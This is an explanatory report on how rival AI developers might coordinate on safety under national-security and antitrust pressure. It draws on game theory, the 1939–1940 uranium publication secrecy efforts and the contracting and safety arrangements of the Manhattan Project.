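# Precedents for coordinating rival AI developers on safety under national-security pressure

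## Why rival developers struggle to agree on safety

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for these developers to slow down together so that safety work could keep up. He also asked for a waiver from antitrust law, which bars agreements between competitors that restrain trade. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours, according to Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026). President Donald Trump refused. He wanted the United States to stay ahead of China and said "Whoever wins AI, wins," according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

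Rival firms and rival states have coordinated secret or dangerous technical work before. Physicists began withholding uranium research in 1939, competing companies built plants for the Manhattan Project (the American wartime programme to make an atomic bomb), and American nuclear utilities founded a safety body after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Most of the wartime arrangements were meant to speed up development, so their lessons for improving safety are limited.

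### Two developers and one test

Suppose two developers are each about to release a model. Each must decide, without knowing what the other will do, whether to run a long safety test or skip it. If both test, each gets a payoff of 3. If both skip, neither gets ahead, both risk an accident, and each gets 1. If only one skips, it reaches the market first and gets 4, while the other gets 0. The numbers are invented, but their ranking is meant to be realistic.

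| One developer's choice | Payoff if the rival tests | Payoff if the rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Test | 3 | 0 |
| Skip | 4 | 1 |
| Skip, with a penalty of 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Skip, if skipping alone pays only 2 | 2 | 1 |

In the first two rows, a developer gets 4 by skipping and 3 by testing if its rival tests, and 1 by skipping and 0 by testing if its rival skips. Skipping is better in both cases, so both developers skip and get 1 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to test doesn't change the outcome, because a developer that fully believes its rival's promise still gains by skipping. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the same outcome among AI companies, which all invest less in safety than they would like while their relative positions stay much the same.

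If any developer that skips testing faces a penalty of 2, skipping yields 2 against a rival that tests, compared with 3 for testing, and −1 against a rival that skips, compared with 0 for testing. Testing is then the better choice whatever the rival does. Any penalty above 1 would be enough if offenders were always caught. If the chance of getting caught is only *p*, the expected penalty is 2*p*, so a penalty of 2 works only when *p* is above one half. Verification, the means by which parties check that others keep an agreement, therefore matters as much as the size of the penalty, because defection (breaking an agreement to gain an advantage over those who keep it) goes unpunished if nobody detects it.

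Developers can also cooperate without a penalty if the lone skipper's payoff falls from 4 to 2, perhaps because customers have started to avoid untested models. Testing is then better if the rival tests (3 against 2), but skipping is still better if the rival skips (1 against 0). The right choice therefore depends on what each developer expects of the other, and both testing and both skipping are stable outcomes. A developer that puts the chance of its rival testing at *q* expects 3*q* from testing and 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*, from skipping, so it should test whenever *q* is above one half. Trust that the rival will test is enough to sustain cooperation without punishment, and information such as published test results can provide grounds for that trust.

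It is hard to tell from AI developers' statements which of these two situations they are in. Anthropic stated in June 2026 that it would expect to slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, which fits a developer for whom 3 beats 2. But a developer facing the original payoffs would also like its rivals to stop, and would lose little by saying so. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, recalls the 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, asked all developers to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. Felstead's explanation is that none could be confident the others would follow. That fits the version in which skipping alone is worth 2. With the original payoffs, a developer would have kept training even if it had been quite sure its rivals would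 pause.

OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) lists five factors that make cooperation more likely, and each has a place in the table. "High trust" raises *q*. "Shared upside" raises the 3 that both developers get from testing, and "low advantage" lowers the 4 that a developer gets from skipping while its rival tests. Either change, if large enough, makes joint testing stable. "Low exposure" raises the 0 that a developer gets when it tests alone. With that change alone, a developer might test when its rival skips, but it would still skip when its rival tests. "Shared downside" lowers the 1 that both get from skipping, and also lowers the 4 if one company's accident would discredit the whole industry. Because the factors have different effects, a policy aimed only at reassuring the careful developer may do little about the careless one.

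The example has one round and two choices, whereas real development goes on for years. In the model used by *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), two teams choose SAFE or UNSAFE at every step of a race and divide the market's benefits in proportion to their speed, while ignoring precautions carries some probability of disaster. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants in a similar repeated game responded to their opponent's earlier choices, and that those who were behind showed a stronger tendency to choose "Unsafe". Company boards may behave differently from volunteers in an experiment, but the result is a reason for some caution about information as a remedy. Even if news that a rival has tested reassures a developer, news that the rival is ahead may alarm it.

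### What national-security pressure changes

National-security pressure, the fear that a foreign rival will gain a decisive advantage, pushes firms and states towards both speed and secrecy. Most obviously, it adds a player who has not signed the agreement. Suppose a foreign developer takes an amount *c* from any domestic developer that stops to test, and nothing from one that skips testing. With the penalty of 2 in force, testing now yields 3 − *c* if the other domestic developer also tests and −*c* if it skips, while skipping yields 2 or −1. Once *c* is greater than 1, skipping is the better choice whatever the other developer does, and the penalty no longer works. The version that relied on trust fails at the same point, because 3 − *c* is then less than the 2 that a lone skipper gets.

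Much therefore depends on how much a developer outside the agreement would gain. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* calls a slowdown confined to American companies "a unilateral handicap". Beijing has given those companies no reason to expect Chinese developers to slow down too. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, note that China's foreign ministry dismissed the calls for pacing as fearmongering, although Singer thinks this may change if Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models.

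ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that the loss would be smaller than people usually assume. The research group Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. Chinese companies stay that close partly by training on the outputs of American models (a practice called distillation), buying specialised training data once it has become cheap, and copying proven methods. The think tank IFP estimates that America's roughly sixteenfold advantage in computing power should give it a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation cuts that lead in half, though ChinaTalk concedes that the evidence for this is scarce. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to learn from, but limits on American computing power would still reduce the lead. Nobody can convert months of lead into the units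 of the example, but if the argument is roughly right, the outsider weakens an agreement without necessarily making it fail.

A developer's willingness to cut safety also depends on how much it minds losing. In a 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1 and can lower it to improve its chance of winning. As presented in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), the model values winning safely at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 0, a team does not care who wins and gains nothing by cutting safety, while if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster. Enmity may be low between two companies in California, but it is plausibly higher between two governments that regard each other as military threats. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk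 of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials in such a race could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind.

Secrecy also makes agreement harder, because developers can trust only what they can observe. Leicht describes verification by independent evaluators who would see a company's internal models, logs and communications, which foreign intelligence services would also want to obtain. The more a government worries about theft, the fewer people it will want to let in, and the less each developer can learn about whether its rivals are keeping their word. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that racing would make it much harder for the United States and China to work together on safety research.

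National-security pressure also brings in a government with powers that no company has. It can use its purchasing to change how much firms earn by cooperating, compel them to comply under threat of penalties, and protect them from lawsuits over their agreements. But it may not use these powers for safety. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe a "US National Project" in which the government itself races to build advanced AI. They rate the risk of losing control as high both there and in a "Light-Touch" world, where the government mostly leaves companies alone. The pressure also comes from outside government. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a halt to AI development partly on the ground that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

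### What antitrust law forbids

Firms that want to cooperate may need protection because agreements between competitors can violate American antitrust law. The central provision, Section 1 of the Sherman Act, outlaws agreements that restrain trade, whatever form they take. Courts condemn some conduct *per se*, without asking whether the parties had a good reason, such as fixing prices or dividing up markets. They judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm.

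A joint pause resembles a kind of agreement that antitrust law usually forbids. Competitors who agree to stop developing and releasing products are, in form, restricting output, and the Supreme Court observed in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* that courts ordinarily condemn such agreements *per se*, without weighing their justifications. The Court made an exception in that case, which concerned televised college football. It weighed the justifications because sports teams cannot offer a competition without some agreement among themselves, but it still ruled against the restraint.

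The legal risk of a pause depends on its design, as Felstead explains. A developer that pauses on its own has made no agreement, so Section 1 hardly applies. If each developer signs a separate contract with a common auditor, which tests models and triggers pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend, though one company's failed test still holds back another company's product. A formal pact carries the most risk. Commitments, notification, verification and consequences for defection would make the pact hold, but a plaintiff would also use them as evidence that it exists. In the example, if the two developers impose the penalty of 2 on each other, it becomes a term of the suspect agreement.

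A safety rationale may not protect rival developers from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Judges have reason to be wary. One of the unnamed antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) points to a long history of industries using safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Yet most of the experts thought existing law could accommodate genuine safety cooperation, and they wanted guidance from the enforcement agencies rather than an exemption. A business lobby chose these experts, so their agreement shows that the view is legally respectable but is weak evidence of how a court would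 rule.

Companies have to decide whether to cooperate on safety before a court rules on whether their agreement violates antitrust law. A company that loses in court can owe three times the harm, and state attorneys general can sue even when federal officials choose not to. The federal agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 (Felstead, 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*). The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that qualifying joint research is judged under the rule of reason and limits damages to the actual harm, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. A law that ordered developers to stop at a given danger threshold would remove most of the difficulty, because developers would be obeying a statute rather than conspiring with each other.

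### Output, secrecy and safety

Rivals can coordinate on output, secrecy or safety, and past cases are easy to misread if these are confused. Coordinating output means agreeing on how much to make, how fast, or when to release it. Wartime governments mostly wanted more output, while pacing means less. Coordinating secrecy means agreeing on what to keep from outsiders. Coordinating safety means agreeing on things like tests, standards and accident reporting. A pause causes so much legal trouble because it is an agreement to limit output, even though its purpose is safety.

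Felstead lists six forms of collaboration between AI developers. Five of them (joint testing, incident sharing, exchange of methods, pooled computing and common standards) leave each company free, at least in principle, to decide what to build and when to release it, while the sixth, a pause, does not. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* makes a similar distinction, noting that a 2014 federal policy statement on cybersecurity gives some reassurance to firms that share technical information about threats but does not necessarily settle whether they may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. This distinction also explains some of the apparent disagreement over whether developers need a waiver. OpenAI's policy chief said that they did not, but he was speaking of safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind that, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI,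 Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, did not appear to concern a broader agreement to slow down.

Wartime production schemes also created different incentives from those of a pacing agreement between AI developers. When a government pays for every tonne of a material, each manufacturer has a reason to produce it whatever the others do, and none has to hold back while a competitor goes ahead. Compliance is also easier to check, because officials can weigh what arrives. A scientist who breaks a pact of secrecy by publishing does so publicly, though a quiet leak is harder to trace. But a developer that cuts a safety test short may leave no sign of it outside the company until something goes wrong. The success of a wartime production scheme is therefore rather weak evidence that a pacing agreement would hold now, unless the scheme also had to stop someone from profiting by defection.

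Four questions help to find out whether it did:

1. **Who had authority or money?** Someone must be able to change the payoffs, and it matters whether that someone cared about safety or mainly about speed.
2. **What did the parties share, and what did they withhold?** The answer shows what they could know about one another, and whom they were trying to keep out. Sometimes that was a partner.
3. **How did they detect and punish defection?** A lack of punishment does not prove that an arrangement was weak. If defecting alone paid badly, the parties may have needed nothing more than information.
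4. **What ended the arrangement?** If it collapsed when the war or the government's money ran out, the emergency was probably holding it together. AI developers may have to keep an agreement through years of ordinary competition, so the arrangements that outlasted their emergencies deserve particular attention.

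## Physicists who withheld uranium research, 1939 to 1942

Physicists in competing laboratories tried twice to keep their work on uranium out of the journals. In early 1939 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard tried to arrange a private agreement by letter and cable, but the attempt collapsed within weeks. In 1940 Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, organised a committee to screen papers for American journals, and this arrangement held. The historian Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret*, judges that Szilard came very close to success and then "failed disastrously". Alex Wellerstein, who has written a history of nuclear secrecy, views Szilard's campaign more favourably. He says in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* that it got physicists thinking about security and led to their first serious system for reviewing papers before publication.

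### Szilard's campaign

Around the start of 1939, physicists learned that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it, a process they called fission. If each fission releases new neutrons that split further nuclei, a chain reaction follows, which could drive a power plant or perhaps a bomb. Whether the reaction keeps going depends on how many neutrons each fission releases. If the average is two, at least half of them must cause another fission, but if it is 3.5, fewer than three in ten need to. Szilard wanted to keep the average number of neutrons per fission secret from Germany.

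He had similarly proposed in 1935 that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists thought, correctly at the time, that his ideas for a chain reaction were unworkable, and they found scientific secrecy alien. In January 1939 he put the idea to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University in New York, whose answer was "Nuts!" Fermi considered a chain reaction unlikely and thought that scientists had a duty to publish.

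On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was Columbia's main competitor, warning of bombs that would be dangerous "particularly in the hands of certain governments". He did not ask Joliot to withhold anything, but called the letter "merely a precaution" and promised a cable if the Americans decided to act. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission work without mentioning secrecy, so the French had good reason to think that Fermi would publish. No cable had come by mid-March, when Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

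The Columbia physicists had found the same thing independently. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Three days later Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, pressed Fermi for secrecy. He disliked the idea but agreed to follow the majority, and asked the journal to hold the papers. When Fermi heard of the French note, he thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard pointed out that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission. He also argued that Joliot would have to agree to secrecy, because Columbia could read the French results while the French could not read Columbia's. This was a fair point about knowledge, but it ignored the credit a laboratory gets for publishing first.

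On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, a friend of Halban's, cabled Paris with a specific plan. Physicists would still submit papers to journals to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. The British physicists Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promised their support and expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. Niels Bohr went along, although he doubted that anyone could keep such results from military experts. A competing group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington promised to withhold future papers, and John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, also joined, which left the French as the main group that had not agreed.

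### Joliot's refusal

Joliot's group replied around 5 April that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late". They had learned that an American news service had already publicised neutron research by Richard Roberts of the Carnegie group. Szilard answered that Roberts had seen a different and harmless kind of neutron, which uranium emits some seconds after fission, and asked again. Joliot cabled back that he thought they should publish. The French then sent *Nature* their estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5), which appeared on 22 April. The decision at Columbia lay with George Pegram, a senior physicist, who concluded that secrecy was hopeless and released the American papers. According to Weart, he did not know how many other laboratories had already agreed.

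Joliot gave what he said were his only reasons in a letter to Szilard on 19 April. He accepted the principle of an agreement, but said it could work only if it covered every laboratory able to do the research. He added that people Szilard had not approached were also studying the question, and that journals and newspapers had already explained how much energy fission might release.

Joliot's colleagues later remembered several more reasons for refusing, which Weart collected. If they withheld their results and others did not, they would lose priority, and perhaps with it the money they needed to develop industrial nuclear power. They found it hard to believe that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia physics. A letter from Fermi or Bohr might have persuaded them. They also expected the private manuscripts to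 leak to Germany and the Soviet Union, thought a bomb was many years away, and knew that Joliot disliked secrecy on principle. These recollections deserve some caution, but a scientist would be unlikely to admit to worries about priority and money in a letter to a competitor. Proof of how many laboratories had already agreed might have persuaded Joliot if he mainly doubted that others would comply, but probably not if he wanted priority.

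The French estimate soon led George Thomson to warn the British government and begin experiments with uranium. In Germany, it led Georg Joos to write to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth to write to the War Office. Official research programmes soon followed in both countries. Weart thinks the paper may also have prompted Soviet physicists to approach their Academy of Sciences.

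### Breit's committee

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Britain and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. Szilard asked the US government's new uranium committee, under Lyman Briggs, to act on secrecy, and proposed extra pay for young physicists who gave up publications before they had established their reputations. The committee did neither. At a meeting in late April 1940, an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

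Szilard had already begun holding back research. He asked the *Physical Review* to delay his own paper on reactor design, and persuaded Fermi's student Herbert Anderson to hold back a doctoral thesis already in proof. He then asked Fermi not to publish a measurement of how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons. Fermi lost his temper, but Pegram eventually asked him to keep the result secret. In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that neutrons could turn ordinary uranium into a new element capable of fission, later named plutonium. Turner had in effect described the easiest route to a bomb, and Szilard persuaded him to delay publication as well.

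Szilard could keep secret only the papers he heard about. On 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had made element 93 (neptunium), the first and most essential step of Turner's route. They had failed to see what their work on new elements had to do with fission, and had broken no promise by publishing it. Protests came from as far away as Britain and helped settle the argument over secrecy.

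By then Breit had found a better method. The physicist Henry Smyth, who wrote the US government's official account of the bomb project, dates Breit's proposal to an April meeting of the National Research Council, a scientific body attached to the National Academy of Sciences. Weart puts it around the beginning of June. Both dates are before the Berkeley letter appeared, so the protests helped Breit gain support for an idea he already had. The council set up a "Reference Committee" to advise journals in every field of military interest, and Breit chaired its uranium subcommittee. In *Gregory Breit*, an interview by Weart (1975), Breit recalled that the subcommittee's official subject was isotopes because he did not want to mention uranium. He also left Szilard out because some colleagues were prejudiced against Szilard.

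Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* describes the procedure. When an editor was unsure about a paper, he sent a copy to Breit, directly or through the main committee's chairman. Breit usually mailed copies to the other members, including Pegram, Briggs, Harold Urey and Eugene Wigner, and then told the editor whether to print the paper. The committee approved harmless papers for publication. It sent sensitive ones only to a few people working on the subject, so that American researchers could still use them.

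Authors could expect to receive credit later. Breit told editors that he hoped eventually to publish the withheld papers with their original dates and an acknowledgment of the authors' public spirit. In January and March 1941 Glenn Seaborg and colleagues submitted two letters reporting the discovery of plutonium. The *Physical Review* held both until 1946, when Tate prepared a batch of 18 withheld papers for publication (APS News, *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published*, 2024). Despite the five-year delay, Seaborg and McMillan shared the 1951 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work. Other authors, whose papers were less important, may have been less lucky.

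### The graphite measurements

Fermi's measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons was probably the most valuable number the Americans withheld. A reactor running on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which was extremely scarce. The German theorist Karl-Heinz Höcker calculated that a carbon reactor could work only if carbon's tendency to absorb neutrons was at most 7.8 millibarns.

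| Estimate for pure carbon | Absorption in millibarns |
|---|---|
| Heisenberg's prediction, 1939 | 3.0 |
| Anderson and Fermi, April 1940 (withheld) | 3.0 |
| Bothe and Jensen, January 1941 | 7.5 |
| American repeat measurement, 1942 | 4.9 |
| Modern value | about 3.2 |

Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen, in Heidelberg, put their figure at 7.5, give or take 1, right at Höcker's limit. Bothe concluded that graphite would not work unless the Germans enriched their uranium, and the German project came to rely on heavy water, of which it never had enough. Weart argues that publishing Fermi's value might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Fermi's value would have matched the prediction of Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading theorist, and given Bothe a reason to suspect his sample.

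After the war Heisenberg blamed Bothe, saying that air between the graphite blocks had spoiled his experiment. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, reject that explanation. Bothe had sent neutrons through a sphere of tightly packed bricks and measured how far they travelled. In a computer model of the experiment, even 1 per cent air would have more than doubled the absorption, but Bothe's data fit graphite with no air gaps. In his calculation, he did use too low a value for how strongly carbon scatters neutrons, which inflated his result by about a fifth. Fermi used the same wrong value.

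The larger problem was boron, which absorbs neutrons so strongly that a few parts per million matter. To separate the effect of impurities from that of carbon, Bothe burned some graphite and measured the ash, not realising that much of the boron escapes during burning. He therefore attributed the missing boron's absorption to carbon. Fermi had done the same test two weeks earlier and could not explain why there was so little boron in his ash. Park and colleagues also think that Fermi's encouraging result of April 1940 was close to the modern value only by luck, given how impure his graphite was.

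One paper concludes that Germany gave up graphite because it lacked a pure enough supply. Wilhelm Hanle, a physicist at Göttingen, found in the spring of 1941 that Bothe's graphite contained boron, and the German Army knew this when it reviewed the project in February 1942. The Army still ruled out carbon because it considered a purer grade practically impossible to make. German manufacturers had lost their imports of American petroleum coke, the best raw material, in January 1940. The Americans solved the problem only after they learned in the winter of 1941–42 of an unusually pure coke in Pennsylvania. They then used the government's highest priority rating to get enough graphite.

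The dispute remains partly open because records from the main German producer are scarce. One of its managers told Heisenberg in 1947 that the firm could have supplied a small quantity of purer graphite in 1940. Park and colleagues suspect that he meant graphite purified by heating, which does not remove boron. According to Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall*, the historian Mark Walker attributes Germany's failure more broadly to a belief among its officials and scientists that nobody could develop nuclear weapons in time for the war. On this evidence, Fermi's number might have kept the German physicists interested in graphite longer but would not have given them purer coke.

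### Flerov and the empty journals

Withholding research could also reveal that secret work was under way. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, with Konstantin Petrzhak, had discovered that uranium sometimes splits even when no neutron hits it. When American physicists published no response, Flerov inferred that they were working in secret. Igor Golovin, who worked with the head of the Soviet bomb project, recalled that this silence helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were developing a bomb. His remark is weak evidence of how much the silence mattered relative to other information, because it comes third-hand, from the bookseller Ptak quoting a book by Herbert York.

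The gap was easy to notice. TIME reported that American scientific bodies had publicly announced "voluntary censorship" and that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one. Szilard had been alert to the same sign in Germany. In April 1940 he wrote to Joliot that Germany was reportedly preventing publications on uranium and working on it in secret, and asked whether this had changed Joliot's mind.

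### Why the journals succeeded where Szilard failed

Neither Szilard nor Breit could force physicists to withhold their work or pay them to do so. In 1939 Szilard had no job, and Fermi, whose reputation might have helped persuade physicists in Paris, did not want the agreement. But Breit worked through an established scientific body, and the editors who cooperated with him controlled what was published. Weart stresses that the government took no part, though Briggs, who sat on the subcommittee, was a federal official. From November 1940, government contracts also gave some uranium researchers money that did not depend on publishing first.

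Both schemes let trusted laboratories share results without revealing them to Germany, but they differed in what participants needed to know about each other. Szilard's plan required physicists in several countries to believe that distant competitors were withholding their results too, and even Pegram did not know how much support it had. Under Breit's system, an author needed to know only that the journals were sending doubtful papers to the same committee.

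Defecting meant publishing, so it was visible in both cases, but in 1939 nobody could undo it. Under Breit's review, an editor could stop a paper before it appeared, so Breit did not need to punish anyone. The review also caught mistakes like the Berkeley letter, which goodwill among authors would not have prevented. Journals kept the submission dates, so authors had less to lose by waiting.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to the plan's design and how much to the war. By the summer of 1940 France was collapsing and British physicists were already silent, so Breit did not need the foreign agreement that Szilard had failed to get. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan only six months earlier.

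Szilard's pact ended when one essential laboratory refused. Breit's committee was still nominally active in June 1945, but by then it had almost nothing to review because most American physicists had joined war projects with their own secrecy rules. The committee never had to restrain laboratories competing for credit in peacetime.

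## The Manhattan Project's industrial contractors

An atomic bomb needs either plutonium or uranium rich in uranium-235, a lighter isotope that makes up less than 1 per cent of natural uranium. Making enough of either required factories far larger than anything the university physicists could run. In September 1942 General Leslie Groves took command of the Manhattan Engineer District, the US Army organisation in charge of the bomb project, and began hiring large companies to build and operate the plants.

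| Company | Main task |
|---|---|
| DuPont | Designed and built a pilot reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee; designed, built and ran the plutonium plants at Hanford, Washington |
| Kellogg, through its Kellex division | Designed the gas diffusion plant at Oak Ridge (K-25), which separated uranium isotopes by pumping a uranium gas through porous barriers |
| Union Carbide, through a subsidiary | Ran K-25 |
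| Tennessee Eastman | Ran the electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge (Y-12), which separated the isotopes with magnets |

Some of these companies, such as DuPont and Union Carbide, were rivals in the civilian chemicals market. But Groves gave each company a different process or stage, so they had little to compete for within the project. The Army duplicated some work, and DuPont ran one of three parallel lines that turned uranium ore into metal, but the Army took the output of all three.

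### One customer

The main contracts repaid a company's costs and usually added a fee. Suppose instead that a company agreed to build a plant for a fixed price of $110 million and expected to spend $100 million. Spending another $5 million on shielding would cut its profit from $10 million to $5 million. Under a contract that repaid all its costs and added a fixed fee of $10 million, it would earn $10 million with or without the shielding. Cost reimbursement therefore removes the financial reward for cutting corners on safety, but it also gives the company little reason to economise.

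The government owned the main plants, so a contractor could not keep producing for itself when its contract ended. President Franklin Roosevelt also ordered the project's managers to use patents to control the project, and the Manhattan District responded with a standard clause that assigned patent rights to the government. It put the clause into new contracts and began renegotiating the old ones. A company that made a discovery therefore could not use it to shut out a competitor after the war.

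Unlike the two AI developers in the earlier example, these companies had no market to win by skipping a safety test, and the Army would pay for the test. They also did not have to agree with each other about output. Each dealt separately with the Army, which avoided the antitrust problem a pact between competitors would have raised.

All this left a few officers with a great deal of power. Kenneth Nichols, who ran the District under Groves, said in Manhattan Project Voices' *General Kenneth Nichols's Interview, Part 3* that he could approve contracts worth up to $5 million without consulting anyone, and that Groves approved anything larger. They formalised this rule only in 1944, when the biggest plants were already well under way.

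### DuPont's one-dollar fee

DuPont had made explosives since 1802 and usually designed and built its own factories. Arthur Compton, who directed the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago (the centre of plutonium research), suggested in August 1942 that the company help with a pilot plant. DuPont agreed in early October to design and build the part that would separate plutonium from used uranium. Groves then asked it to take on the whole plutonium effort, including the full-scale reactors.

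DuPont hesitated because reactors were far outside its experience and it was already short of technical staff. "We were asked to take on a job about equivalent to perpetual motion," its president, Walter Carpenter, later said, according to the Nuclear Museum. DuPont sent some of its best engineers to Chicago for a week to review the research. They concluded that regular production might be possible in 1945 if every assumption proved favourable, but that the odds were poor. Groves told Carpenter that Roosevelt considered the project of the utmost importance and that the outcome of the war might depend on DuPont. Groves issued a letter of intent on 1 December 1942, one day before Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first sustained nuclear chain reaction. According to another Nuclear Museum account, a telephone call from Roosevelt finally persuaded Carpenter, but the Department of Energy's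 *DuPont Company* does not mention the call.

DuPont refused to make a profit because it feared for its reputation. It had supplied 40 per cent of the Allies' smokeless powder in the First World War, and critics later called it a "merchant of death". It agreed to return any profit to the government, give up all patent rights and leave the atomic weapons business after the war. The contract still needed a fee for legal reasons, so the parties set it at one dollar. According to Groves's memoir, excerpted in Isegoria's *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example of the luminous watch-dial*, the government paid the dollar soon after Japan's defeat, but its auditors then disallowed part of it because the contract's full term had not run. Time's *How to Make a Buck* instead reported in 1950 that the government had only just paid.

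In return for DuPont giving up profit, the government agreed to cover any losses or liabilities. Roosevelt initialled a letter that set out the government's responsibility for the unusual hazards. Groves was thinking of the women who painted luminous watch dials during the First World War, some of whom fell ill years later from swallowing radium paint. DuPont did not want to face claims if plutonium workers developed similar illnesses in the 1960s. Subcontractors received the same protection.

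An indemnity like this can make a company less careful, because somebody else pays for its accidents. DuPont's concern for its reputation and its engineers' habits probably did more to keep it careful than fear of lawsuits, but the contract could not guarantee that every contractor would behave the same way. Without the indemnity, DuPont might not have taken the job.

DuPont also insisted on complete control of the plutonium project. According to the Department of Energy, Groves and Compton welcomed this because it spared them from coordinating a company with a university. Many of the Chicago scientists at first resented their subordinate role. Their disagreement with DuPont about the size of the reactors later became the project's best-known engineering dispute.

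### Factories closed to inspectors

The Army relied on *compartmentalisation*, giving each worker or site only the information needed for its task, so that a spy at one plant could learn little about the others. Many workers did not know what they were making. In the Nuclear Museum's *William J. Wilcox, Jr.'s Interview (2006)*, Wilcox, a chemist whom Tennessee Eastman hired in 1943, recalls that staff could refer to uranium only by the codename "Tuballoy" and risked prison if they used its real name.

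The Manhattan District (1947) acknowledged in the official history of its safety programme that, for secrecy, it barred state labour inspectors and workers' injury insurers from most sites. The part of a company that worked on the bomb often had no daily contact with the parent company's safety staff. To hide the sites' size and location, the District combined all their orders for safety posters and similar materials from the National Safety Council and sent them through another Army office.

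The Army substituted its own safety checks. It required each main contractor to run an accident-prevention programme and to answer for its subcontractors' accidents. Main contractors with 1,000 or more workers also had to employ a full-time safety engineer. Army inspectors visited the sites, and a board of officers and specialists investigated each fatal accident. The safety staff could not widely circulate reports on unusual hazards, so they travelled between sites and told people in person what they needed to know. The safety engineers could only advise. The officers in charge of building or running each plant were responsible for safety and also had to meet the deadlines.

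Some of the resulting precautions were thorough. At Y-12, maintenance workers had to enter tanks with exposed high-voltage parts. A worker first telephoned the control room to have the current cut, then turned off a switch on the tank. The key came out of the switch only in the off position, and only that key opened the tank's doors. Opening the doors also cut the current, and the worker hung a grounding hook on the electrical parts before going in. The District also found that safety could save labour. A crew cleaning dust from overhead beams worked so much faster with belts and lifelines that the contractor could halve the number of people on the job.

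The District calculated that its injury rates averaged 62 per cent below those of comparable private industry over about 848 million hours of work, and that this had saved 94 lives. The safety programme cost about $2.8 million, or roughly a dollar a month per employee. This is good evidence that a customer who pays for safety can make building sites less dangerous, but nobody outside the Army checked the figures, and they leave out Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs. They are also of little use for judging radiation safety, because a separate medical programme dealt with radioactive materials, and wartime counts of injuries that kept people off work would not have included an illness that appeared ten years later.

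### Uranium solutions at Oak Ridge

A travelling safety engineer could warn only of the hazards he knew about. In *Los Alamos From Below*, Richard Feynman tells how the staff at Oak Ridge came close to storing enriched uranium in dangerous quantities because nobody had explained the physics to them. He was working at Los Alamos at the time and told the story publicly some thirty years later.

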